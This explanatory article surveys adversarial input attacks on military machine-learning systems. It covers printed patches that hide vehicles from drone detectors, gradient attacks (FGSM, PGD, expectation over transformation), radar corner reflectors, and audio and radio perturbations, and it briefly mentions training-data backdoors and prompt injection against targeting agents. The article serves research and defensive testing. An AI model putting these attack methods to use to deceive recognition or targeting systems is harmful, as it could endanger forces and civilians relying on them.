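# Input manipulation attacks on military machine-learning systems and the limits of adversarial testing

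## What is an input manipulation attack on a military system?

An input manipulation attack is a deliberate change to what a trained machine-learning model senses or reads, made to cause the model to produce a wrong output. The attacker usually alters the scene in front of the sensor rather than the model. Researchers also call this an evasion attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised or chosen to make a model err.

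*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a trial of this kind. The researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. On some runs the Jeep carried adversarial patches, which are printed or painted patterns optimised to disturb a vision model. The researchers then ran the footage through three models trained to find vehicles or other objects in aerial images. Patches added to images digitally reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches had less effect. At around 100 feet, they kept the software from locating the Jeep correctly, and it marked the vehicle as two separate objects, although a person watching the same video would still have seen a Jeep. At greater heights, the camera could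 no longer resolve the pattern and the effect vanished.

### What the model computes

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, write it as *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input and θ stands for the parameters. For a photograph, *x* is a long list of pixel values. During training, an algorithm uses examples with known answers to adjust θ and shrink the gap between the model's output and the right answer. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model computes outputs for new inputs. A model that sorts pictures into classes typically gives one probability per class, such as 0.7 for "truck" and 0.2 for "car". A detector must also locate objects within a larger scene, so many detectors compute an objectness score, which estimates how likely a given patch of the image is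 to contain any object.

The system reports a vehicle only when its score passes a set threshold, so an attacker can hide the vehicle by pushing its score below that threshold. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) includes a table of physical results, credited to an earlier work, for a car park that a drone filmed from about 60 metres. A printed patch reduced a car's average objectness score to between 0.21 and 0.75 of its normal value, depending on the conditions. If a car normally scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50, the smallest of these reductions lowers the score to about 0.67 and the system still reports the car, but the largest lowers it to about 0.19 and the system misses the car. Lowering the threshold would let the system detect some of the hidden cars, but it would also cause more false alarms.

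Some of the loss in detection accuracy comes from just covering part of the car. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a summary measure of accuracy, from 56% to 20%. An optimised pattern in the same place cut it to 6%.

Hiding an object produces a false negative, in which the system fails to report something that is there. A false positive is a report of something that is not there. Zhang and colleagues match these errors to two old military aims. Stealth, through camouflage and concealment, causes false negatives. Decoys cause false positives, which waste the time of the people who must check each report, until they may have to ignore the software. The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses separate standard measures for the two errors. Its manual on operational testing of AI defines recall as the share of real objects that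 the model finds, and precision as the share of its reports that are correct (DoD, 2024). If ten trucks are present and an enemy hides four, recall falls from 100% to 60% while precision does not change. If the enemy instead adds ten convincing decoys, recall stays at 100% and precision drops to 50%.

An attack can also make a system classify one kind of object as another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for a NATO air-power centre, gives the example of an autonomous weapon that misidentifies friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. This is a false negative for the friendly class and a false positive for the enemy class, which may well be the most dangerous combination.

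### From the scene to the action

The model is one part of a larger system. Papernot and colleagues describe a general sequence in which the system collects data, processes them digitally, runs the model, and passes the output to a person or machine that acts on it. For a military system, it helps to split this sequence a little further.

| Stage | What happens | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
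| Scene | Vehicles, people, signals and background are present | Paint, cover, move or add objects; transmit misleading signals |
| Sensor | A camera, radar, antenna or microphone turns energy into numbers | Blind it or drown it in noise |
| Data link | A network carries the numbers to a computer | Break in and alter the data, or block them |
| Model | The trained function turns numbers into scores | Tamper with the parameters, or earlier with the training data |
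| Operator | A person reads the output and accepts or rejects it | Swamp the person with false reports |
| Action | The force tracks, strikes, reroutes or does nothing | Alter the output or the order before anyone acts on it |

An attacker can manipulate a system's input by changing the physical scene or by altering the data as it travels over the data link. Changing the scene requires no access to any computer, while altering the data requires a break-in but gives the attacker control over every pixel. Zhang and colleagues assume that a military attacker has to use the physical route. They note that an intruder already inside the network could also launch more destructive attacks than a subtle change to an image.

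A wrong score does not always lead to a wrong action. Many real systems combine several models, and *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that their weaknesses are less clear than those of a single model. In the framework it proposes, the attacker's best move depends on the defending system's current state, so the effect of the same false input may range from large to negligible depending on when it arrives.

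Human review is also more likely to catch decoys than hidden vehicles. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues use for their analysis, people can look at only a small percentage of the incoming intelligence, so software screens it first and people review its positive detections. A reviewer may well catch a decoy, but nobody is asked to look at a vehicle that the software fails to detect.

### What separates it from other attacks

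The main technical difference between evasion and data poisoning is when the attack happens. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places evasion at the deployment stage, after the model has been trained. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns something false. A backdoor attack combines the two. Someone first poisons the training data so that the model reacts wrongly to a particular mark, and later puts that mark into the scene. Wendt, in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, cites researchers who added a small yellow rectangle to training pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The trained model then tended to misread other stop signs with the same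 mark.

In model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, an attacker tries to learn a model's design or parameters. The attacker need not cause any wrong output, but the knowledge makes later manipulation easier. Wendt also lists misuse, in which a model works as intended but for a bad purpose, such as faking video of a real person.

A successful input manipulation attack makes a system's output wrong while the picture stays clear and the system runs normally. Ordinary jamming floods a receiver so that little or no usable information gets through, and operators can often notice that they have lost the signal. Hacking means unauthorised access to data or machines. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, stress that an enemy can deceive a learned system without that access, by exposing it to the right external input. Emergency teams trained to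 handle computer intrusions would therefore find no intruder. Waltzman and Szayna mention an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to label it a mousetrap.

That example shows that models also fail with no enemy involved. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats hostile attack and the hazards of the operating environment as separate sources of risk for military AI. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then diverted at the last minute. The institute mentions the case in connection with reported glitches in the drone's lock-on mode, though to an outside observer a glitch can look the same as a successful deception.

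### Where armed forces use machine learning

Reconnaissance is the most obvious military use of machine learning. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes defence surveillance as increasingly dependent on learned object detectors, which run on drones, other mobile systems and fixed sensor networks. Their output can feed larger systems. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. A senior official credited the system with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. That is about 340 targets a day, which puts any human check under time pressure.

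Machine-learning models do part of the steering on drones. TWZ's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes Ukrainian drones whose software recognises, classifies and tracks objects and recommends actions to the operator, if there is one. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also describes systems that navigate the last stretch to the target and systems that analyse sound and text for intelligence, which it says reduces human labour by 99 percent. It says these systems do not typically find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

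Ground vehicles and signals analysis also belong on the list. A Pentagon briefing for NDIA, an American defence-industry association, named these pilot cases for its testing work: a light robotic combat vehicle, unmanned underwater vehicles and "cognitive electronic warfare", which applies learning methods to radio and radar signals.

Decision support is a newer field. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on software agents that propose targets to commanders. When such tools use language models, an enemy can also manipulate the documents and messages they take as input, an attack researchers call prompt injection. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual does not cover tools based on language models because it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns to act by trial and reward) until test procedures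 for them mature.

### The opponent

Whether any of these systems is secure depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model states what that attacker wants, knows and can change. In Woo and Lee's threat model, the attacker wants to lower the detector's confidence that a vehicle is present, knows the detector completely, and can print patterns and put them on or around the vehicle. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), the attacker instead wants to hide cars in only one chosen locality, but in varying environmental conditions.

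In theory, what an attacker can do depends most on how much they know about the target model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the wide range between these grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Zhang and colleagues expect a real military opponent to fall in that range. Researchers often test white-box attacks because they represent the worst case for the defender, but a successful white-box attack doesn't show whether an attacker without full knowledge of the model could also succeed.

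Military deception also differs from the misuse of consumer products. Someone who coaxes a commercial chatbot into giving forbidden advice is also attacking a model through its input, but the company often runs the model on its own computers, where it can study the attempts and change the product, and users tend to share tricks that work. A state opponent is better placed than a chatbot user. Alhajjar points out that the other side in a conflict has the time, energy and ability to construct these attacks, and that armed forces most want to send machines into enemy-held areas, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. Papernot and colleagues explain that a model's measured accuracy is an average over data like its training data. That average can be high even if the model is badly wrong on rare inputs, and an adversary can search for those inputs.

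Such an opponent also has a reason to keep a working attack secret. Zhang and colleagues write that once a defender detects an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial, and they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) describes a method used openly. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys gives any one such paint scheme a "brief shelf life" because the other side would retrain its classifier. It therefore makes sense to save a working method for when it matters most. This is an inference from incentives, not an observed case, but if it is right, the absence of detected attacks in service is weak evidence that a system is safe.

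Defenders test systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. A developmental test examines a system while engineers are still building it, and DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for the results to inform both the design and the plans for use. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing at this stage. An operational test tries the whole system, with its users, in conditions like those of real use. For cybersecurity tests of this kind, DoD (2023) lists network defenders, help desks and connected systems among the things to represent. A red team plays the adversary to find weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* programme is building one for battlefield AI, whose operational security risks the agency says "remain largely unknown".

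## Why can a small change in the input change a model's answer?

A model's score for a picture depends on thousands of pixel values. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large effect when they all move the score in the same direction, and an attacker who knows the model can calculate those changes. Researchers have known this since 2013 but still disagree about why training produces models with this weakness.

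### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. For a classifier *f*, a picture *x* and a wrong label *l*, this is the smallest *r* for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded for every network and every picture they tried. In one set of examples, the changes made a network label photographs of quite different things as ostriches. The average change was 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and people could hardly see it.

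One small network misread 2% of ordinary handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised its error rate only to 2.2%, but changes of about the same size that were designed to fool it raised the rate to 100%. In another test, a classifier still got 51% of the digits right even after noise made them almost unreadable to people.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" that are close to nearly every real image but that random sampling almost never hits. Later work showed that this explanation was misleading.

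### How an attacker calculates the change

The standard way to find an input change that alters a model's answer uses the same mathematics as training. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for a given example, and it is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter or input value rose slightly. Training uses the gradient for the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the gradient for the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Battista Biggio's group published an attack of this kind in 2013.

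Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ the altered one, *y* the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss. ∇<sub>x</sub> *L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount, whichever raises the loss. To get a specific wrong answer, the attacker replaces *y* with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains.

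In the best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel made a network label a panda as a gibbon. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a change of 0.1 per pixel made a network misclassify 87% of the images, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

The gradient describes the slope of the loss only at the current input, and the slope can change as soon as the input moves. An iterated attack deals with this by taking a small step, recomputing the gradient and stepping again. After each step, it pulls the input back inside the permitted limit if necessary. The usual version, projected gradient descent, repeats this update:

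*x*<sup>(k+1)</sup> = Π(*x*<sup>(k)</sup> + η · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> *L*))

Here *k* is the step number, η is the size of each step, and Π is the operation that pulls the input back. Iterated attacks need more computing than single-step attacks, but they are usually more successful.

### Why small changes add up

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. A simple linear model, for example, might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels gives it 10,000 inputs, and each weight has a size of 0.01, with some positive and some negative. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, and together they add 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.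 That is enough to move a score from −1 to +1, which raises the probability from 27% to 73% if the model uses the usual logistic function to turn scores into probabilities.

Suppose that each pixel moves by the same 0.02, but in a random direction. Each one still changes the score by 0.0002, but about half of the changes are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel out. The total change has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the attacker's shift. In general, if each of *n* inputs moves by ε and the weights have an average size of *m*, the worst-case shift is ε*mn*, while the typical random shift is about ε*m*√*n*. The attacker's shift is therefore about √*n* times larger than a random one.

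Testers therefore learn very little from random noise about the effect of a chosen input. In the example, a tester who tried a million random changes could expect the largest shift towards the wrong answer to be about 0.1. The tester might well conclude that the model was stable, even though a chosen change could produce a shift of 2.0.

Training on random noise is also a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training it with random noise of the same size per pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training it on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

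### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are vulnerable because they behave much like the linear model above. Designers choose nearly linear components because these make networks easier to train. As evidence, the researchers changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the direction given by the gradient signs. The network's scores changed almost linearly, and its answers stayed wrong across a wide range of sizes of change, so adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space.

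The linear account is incomplete. If a network were fully linear, a single-step attack would work as well as an iterated one, but iterated attacks do better. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that deep networks are linear only over short distances. Small attacks cover only short distances, so the adding-up argument still applies to them.

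Another explanation, proposed by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is that pictures contain faint patterns that help to predict the right label but that people do not notice. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the picture can make them point to a different label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns these patterns along with the ones people use.

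"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with pictures from CIFAR-10. The researchers picked a random class for each picture, altered the picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the altered pictures looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on normal pictures with correct labels, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The visible contents of the training pictures were no guide to their labels, so the new network must have learned something real about cats from the small alterations.

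In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with medical scans and found the same effect, so it isn't limited to one collection of photographs. Networks trained only on the seemingly mislabelled images scored 59% on one task where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on another where guessing gives 50%.

Researchers disagree about how meaningful these non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used them to train models by self-supervised methods, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. On one dataset, a model trained with labels reached 65% of its usual accuracy from non-robust features alone, but a self-supervised model that learns by comparing images reached only 7%. They conclude that the features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training.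 People may also be able to detect these features to some extent. In tests described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed the machine's wrong label well above chance for most of the adversarial images. The dispute matters little to a force whose classifier learned from labelled examples, because an attacker can exploit a shortcut as well as a "real" feature.

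Other researchers explain adversarial examples through geometry. Under certain assumptions, most points in a large region of a space with very many dimensions lie close to the region's edge, so a small change can move them out of it. Researchers have used this fact in several theorems to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked whether real images meet the assumptions. They found that each class of images fills only a tiny part of the space, so the theorems they examined don't establish that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real images.

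They then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Attacks became easier as the resolution rose. For one type of network, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell about tenfold. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Whatever the cause, using a higher-resolution camera doesn't necessarily make a system safer, at least against an attacker who controls individual pixels.

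Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real pictures of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, or dimensions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 dimensions. Most of these images look like noise to a person. A set with that many dimensions spreads through almost the whole space of possible images, so a picture of a dog or a truck is never far from it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions, although even the best had about 250. This is a correlation, because nobody had trained the networks specifically to shrink the sets.

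*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes an explanation that links features to the adding-up argument. Networks seem to store more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and together they have a large effect on the feature that matters. In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap generally made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether such training reduces overlap, and they had to measure the overlap indirectly.

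Salvatore and colleagues state that the field has no agreed explanation, as do Gorton and Lewis. Several of the theories could be partly right at once. Some narrower points seem settled. Adversarial examples are not rare accidents of one training run, and networks trained in the standard way pick up useful patterns that an attacker can flip. Making a network more resistant to attack can also lower its ordinary accuracy. On one of the medical tasks that Mouton and colleagues studied, training against attacks lowered it from 89% to 76%.

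### Why the attack needs neither pictures nor invisibility

The formulas above work on any list of numbers, whether they are pixels, radar echoes, radio samples or sound pressures. If a model computes its output from many numbers and an attacker can influence enough of them, small changes can add up. How freely the attacker can change the numbers depends on the type of input. Biggio told Communications of the ACM that an attacker can do almost anything with pixels, but the bytes of a computer program have specific meanings, so changing them carelessly would break the program.

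The limit on the size of the change is also mostly a research convention. Researchers keep ε small so that nobody can dispute the right answer. If the picture still looks like a panda, then "gibbon" is an error. In war, a tank is still a tank whatever someone paints on it, and the attacker needs only a wrong output. The attacker can therefore make large, obvious changes, as long as no person sees the image and corrects the result. Hava Siegelmann, who started a DARPA programme on deception of AI, gave the magazine the example of a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows, which a vision system took for a herd of cows.

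### Optimised inputs and unfamiliar ones

Models also fail on inputs that nobody has optimised. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data, such as a vehicle type missing from the training pictures or a familiar one half buried in snow. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise. For 98% of them, the classifier assigned more than 50% probability to some digit, and its average confidence in those errors was 93%. This is consistent with the earlier point about noise, because a little random noise added to a real digit leaves it close to the training data, while an image made entirely of noise is far from any training example.

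An optimised input can be very close to familiar data and still cause an error, because someone has searched for the direction of change that does the most harm. Optimised inputs therefore need different remedies from unfamiliar ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that rejected every pure-noise image they tested, but it still failed when they moved such an image one step along the gradient.

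The two weaknesses may share a cause. When Mouton and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on images with blur, noise, compression and similar damage, its accuracy on one task fell from 89% to 25% without any attacker. They attribute much of that drop to non-robust features. An enemy can also choose an unfamiliar input on purpose. Striped paint on a truck may confuse a classifier because its training data contained no striped trucks, and an enemy could discover this by guessing and painting a truck, without computing a gradient.

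### Patterns that work under many conditions

A change calculated for one image often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that this led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a real threat.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a method called expectation over transformation to get around the problem. The attacker first describes the range of conditions the pattern will face, such as different angles, distances and lighting. Call this range *T*, and let *t*(*x*′) be the altered object as it appears under one particular condition *t*. The attacker then looks for the pattern that maximises the average

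E<sub>t∼T</sub>[log *P*(*y*<sub>target</sub> | *t*(*x*′))]

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer the attacker wants. At each step, a computer draws a sample of conditions, simulates how the object would look under each, calculates the gradients and averages them. A change that helps from only one angle tends to disappear in the average, while a change that helps from many angles survives. A second average keeps the altered object looking close enough to the original.

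The research group used the method to make a 3D-printed toy turtle that a Google classifier labelled as a rifle from various angles. Andrew Ilyas, one of the makers, told Communications of the ACM that it worked better than he had expected.

The method depends on how accurately the attacker describes the conditions. If the simulation leaves out haze, a different lens or the way a printer changes colours, the pattern is not optimised for them. A pattern that works well on average can also fail from particular angles. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to make the simulation more realistic for decals on vehicle roofs. They measured the colours that their printer could produce and included that limit in the optimisation, along with the blurring of fine detail at altitude.

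As in Woo and Lee's tests, much of the apparent success against object detectors came from simply having a pattern on the vehicle. In simulated aerial images, the optimised decals outperformed control decals of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points against any of the four detectors.

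## How are radar, radio, sound and heat sensors fooled?

Gradient attacks work on radar, radio, sound and heat data as well as on photographs, but getting the altered numbers into the sensor is harder. A radar measures echoes and a heat camera measures thermal radiation, so a printed colour pattern that disturbs an ordinary camera has little or no effect on either. The attacker needs something physical that changes what the target sensor measures.

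In a digital test of such an attack, researchers alter recorded data just before the model processes it. In a simulation, they calculate how a real object or transmitter would change the signal. In a physical test, they put that object or transmitter in front of a real sensor. Most evidence on radar and radio comes from digital tests and simulations, while attacks on heat cameras and lidar have been tested physically.

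### Synthetic aperture radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines radar echoes collected along a flight path into an image. It works at night and through smoke and vegetation. Each pixel's brightness shows how much radar energy the matching spot on the ground sends back, which depends on the surface's shape, material and angle, not its colour. People need special training to read these images, so interpreting them is an obvious job for a model. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that attackers also have less need to be subtle if few people can interpret the image.

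The simplest tool for changing a SAR image is a corner reflector, made of three flat metal plates at right angles to each other. A radar wave that enters the corner bounces off the plates and travels back the way it came, so even a small reflector produces a very bright spot. According to Zhang and colleagues at RAND, a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section (a measure of how strongly an object shows up on radar) of 500 square metres, which is enough to obscure nearby objects.

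Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested reflectors against a model that finds vehicles in SAR images and sorts them into ten types. They used real radar images of military vehicles set into larger radar scenes, and added the calculated reflection of a one-foot reflector. The model's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32% with reflectors on the vehicles, but stayed at 57% with reflectors at random places in the scene. After retraining, the model reached 56% with reflectors on the vehicles.

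On this evidence, reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle from a defender who has time to retrain the model. They also attract attention, because a bright spot in a SAR image usually means something man-made, and the defender can send a camera to check. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker with a suitable transmitter could put false information anywhere in a SAR image and deceive people as well as software, although this requires very accurate tracking of the radar. An attacker who can do that has little reason to target only the model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, digital attacks aside, recognition models did not seem to give SAR any new weakness that an attacker would exploit in the field.

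Later work has looked for better positions for the reflectors. RAND's researchers had optimised positions on only a few images. Lemeire and colleagues optimised the position and orientation of reflectors on and around a vehicle for an attacker who doesn't know the direction from which the radar will look. They rely on the fact that SAR processing is close to linear, so the image of a vehicle with reflectors is roughly the image of the vehicle plus the image of the reflectors. The attacker looks for the set of reflectors *R* that maximises

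(1/*N*) Σ<sub>n</sub> *L*( *f*( *O*(*S*, *a*<sub>n</sub>) + *O*(*R*, *a*<sub>n</sub>) ), *y* )

where *S* is the original scene, *a*<sub>n</sub> is one of *N* viewing angles, *O* is the process that turns a scene into an image, and *f*, *y* and *L* are the classifier, the correct label and the loss, as before. This is the same averaging idea that made the toy turtle look like a rifle from many sides.

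The simulated attack, using four reflectors and full knowledge of the classifier, had a fooling rate of 69.1%, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right without the reflectors and wrong with them. Four reflectors placed at random over the same range of directions had a rate of only 7.4%, so the bright spots they create don't alone explain the result. Three optimised reflectors reached 40.7% and eight reached 82.2%. When the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, a single reflector reached up to 99.2%.

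These numbers are hard to compare with RAND's, because RAND's model had to find vehicles in a large scene, while the *SAIPAS* classifier only had to name a vehicle in the middle of a small picture. Some assumptions also favour the attacker. The simulation leaves out radar shadows and waves that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. The researchers didn't know the original radar's signal strength, so they chose a value that made a reflector half as bright as the brightest parts of a typical vehicle. The attacker must know the radar's technical specifications, place the reflectors precisely and realign them if the vehicle moves. Retraining the classifier on images with reflectors defeated the attack in RAND's simulation, but Lemeire and colleagues did not test this.

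A text revised in October 2026 reports that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind, as distinct from ordinary radar jamming, on a SAR recognition model. More recent proposals haven't changed that. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, describe an attack that weakens the signal (attenuation). They see strong potential for carrying it out with electronic jamming, but nobody has demonstrated it physically.

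SAR models may also be less reliable than their accuracy suggests. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes models that seem to resist attacks only because they rely heavily on the background around the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues note that all the pictures of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene in the standard collection of SAR vehicle images, which they and RAND both used. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising the ground. *SRAW-Attack* also finds that SAR images contain less information than photographs, so attacks on them often need more visible changes.

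Some radars also use models to recognise the type of jamming an enemy is using. Researchers usually calculate attacks on these models using stored data, but a real radar first passes incoming signals through its electronics and then compares them with the pulse it sent out. An attack calculated without these steps may not work on a signal that goes through them. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) proposes an attack that works directly on the radar's signal over time and accounts for this processing.

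### Sound

Zhang and colleagues also tested a model that identifies speakers by their voices. In their scenario, a force expects the enemy to intercept its spoken messages, so it alters the speech before sending it. The force's own listener must still understand the words, which limits how much the force can alter the speech.

A speaker-recognition model identified 100 Mandarin speakers from recordings with an average accuracy of 82%. An optimised attack, which adds faint noise calculated from a model's gradients, reduced this to 70%. Accuracy fell to 75% when the volume was turned down, 56% when ordinary static was added, and 32% when the sampling rate was lowered. Even a small reduction in the sampling rate, which is the number of measurements per second in a recording, lowered accuracy although people could not hear the difference.

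The comparison was somewhat unfair to the optimised attack. Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool speech-to-text software, but the RAND researchers used it against speaker identification. It did much better at its original task. The researchers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that a transcription model wrote "continue forward", while the recording sounded the same to people. The comparison therefore shows that crude changes can beat an optimised attack borrowed from another task, but not that they would beat one designed for speaker identification.

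Crude changes still have practical advantages, since they require no knowledge of the model and no calculation. But RAND proposes countering the sampling-rate attack by training models on recordings with many different rates, or by converting all recordings to the lowest rate. This suggests that the altered speech worked mainly because it was out of distribution, in which case the defender can fix the problem with broader training data. The crude changes were also easy to detect. In a statistical plot of the recordings, each type of crude change formed a separate group, while clips from the optimised attack were much harder to tell from normal speech.

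Sending sound over a real link causes problems for both sides. When the researchers transmitted clips by radio, static made transcription fail for altered and unaltered clips alike. A newer attack, FAKEBOB, needs only the ability to query a model, and its developers reported success rates of 70–100% when they played the sound through the air. However, such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Zhang and colleagues still thought in 2022 that attacks on sound could be approaching operational relevance, and they were more worried about these attacks than about those on SAR.

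### Radio

Researchers have attacked radio models since at least 2018, mostly models that recognise modulation. A modulation is a scheme for sending data by varying the strength, phase or frequency of a radio wave, and anyone who intercepts an unknown signal needs to know its modulation to decode it. These models receive a short series of measurements, each with two numbers that together describe the wave's strength and phase at that moment.

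Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* that a calculated disturbance about as strong as the background noise could make a classifier wrong every time. If a signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, that disturbance has about a tenth of the signal's power. They used a public collection of simulated signals with 11 types of modulation, and added the disturbance to the 128 pairs of numbers that made up each example.

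This first version of the attack required the attacker to know the exact signal in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also calculated a universal disturbance, a single pattern that works on many signals. At a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the classifier's accuracy and did far more damage than random noise of the same power, which they used to represent ordinary jamming. It was about as effective when they designed it on a different network, and it still worked when they shifted it in time, so the attacker would not have to synchronise with the transmitter.

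These tests assumed that the disturbance reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker designed it. A real radio signal passes through a channel, which includes everything that happens to the wave on the way. It gets weaker with distance, and it bounces off buildings and the ground, so several delayed copies arrive together. If *x* is the legitimate signal and δ is the disturbance, the receiver gets

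*r* = *H*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *H*<sub>2</sub>δ + noise

where *H*<sub>1</sub> is the channel from the transmitter and *H*<sub>2</sub> is the channel from the attacker.

The effect of *H*<sub>2</sub> is easiest to understand with a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker designs a disturbance that would shift the score by 2.0, and the channel halves its strength and rotates its phase by an angle φ. The shift is then 2.0 × 0.5 × cos φ, which is 1.0 with no rotation, zero at 90 degrees and −1.0 at 180 degrees. A negative shift makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The channel also weakens random noise from a jammer, but the rotation does not make the noise less effective, because it was not designed to push the score in a particular direction.

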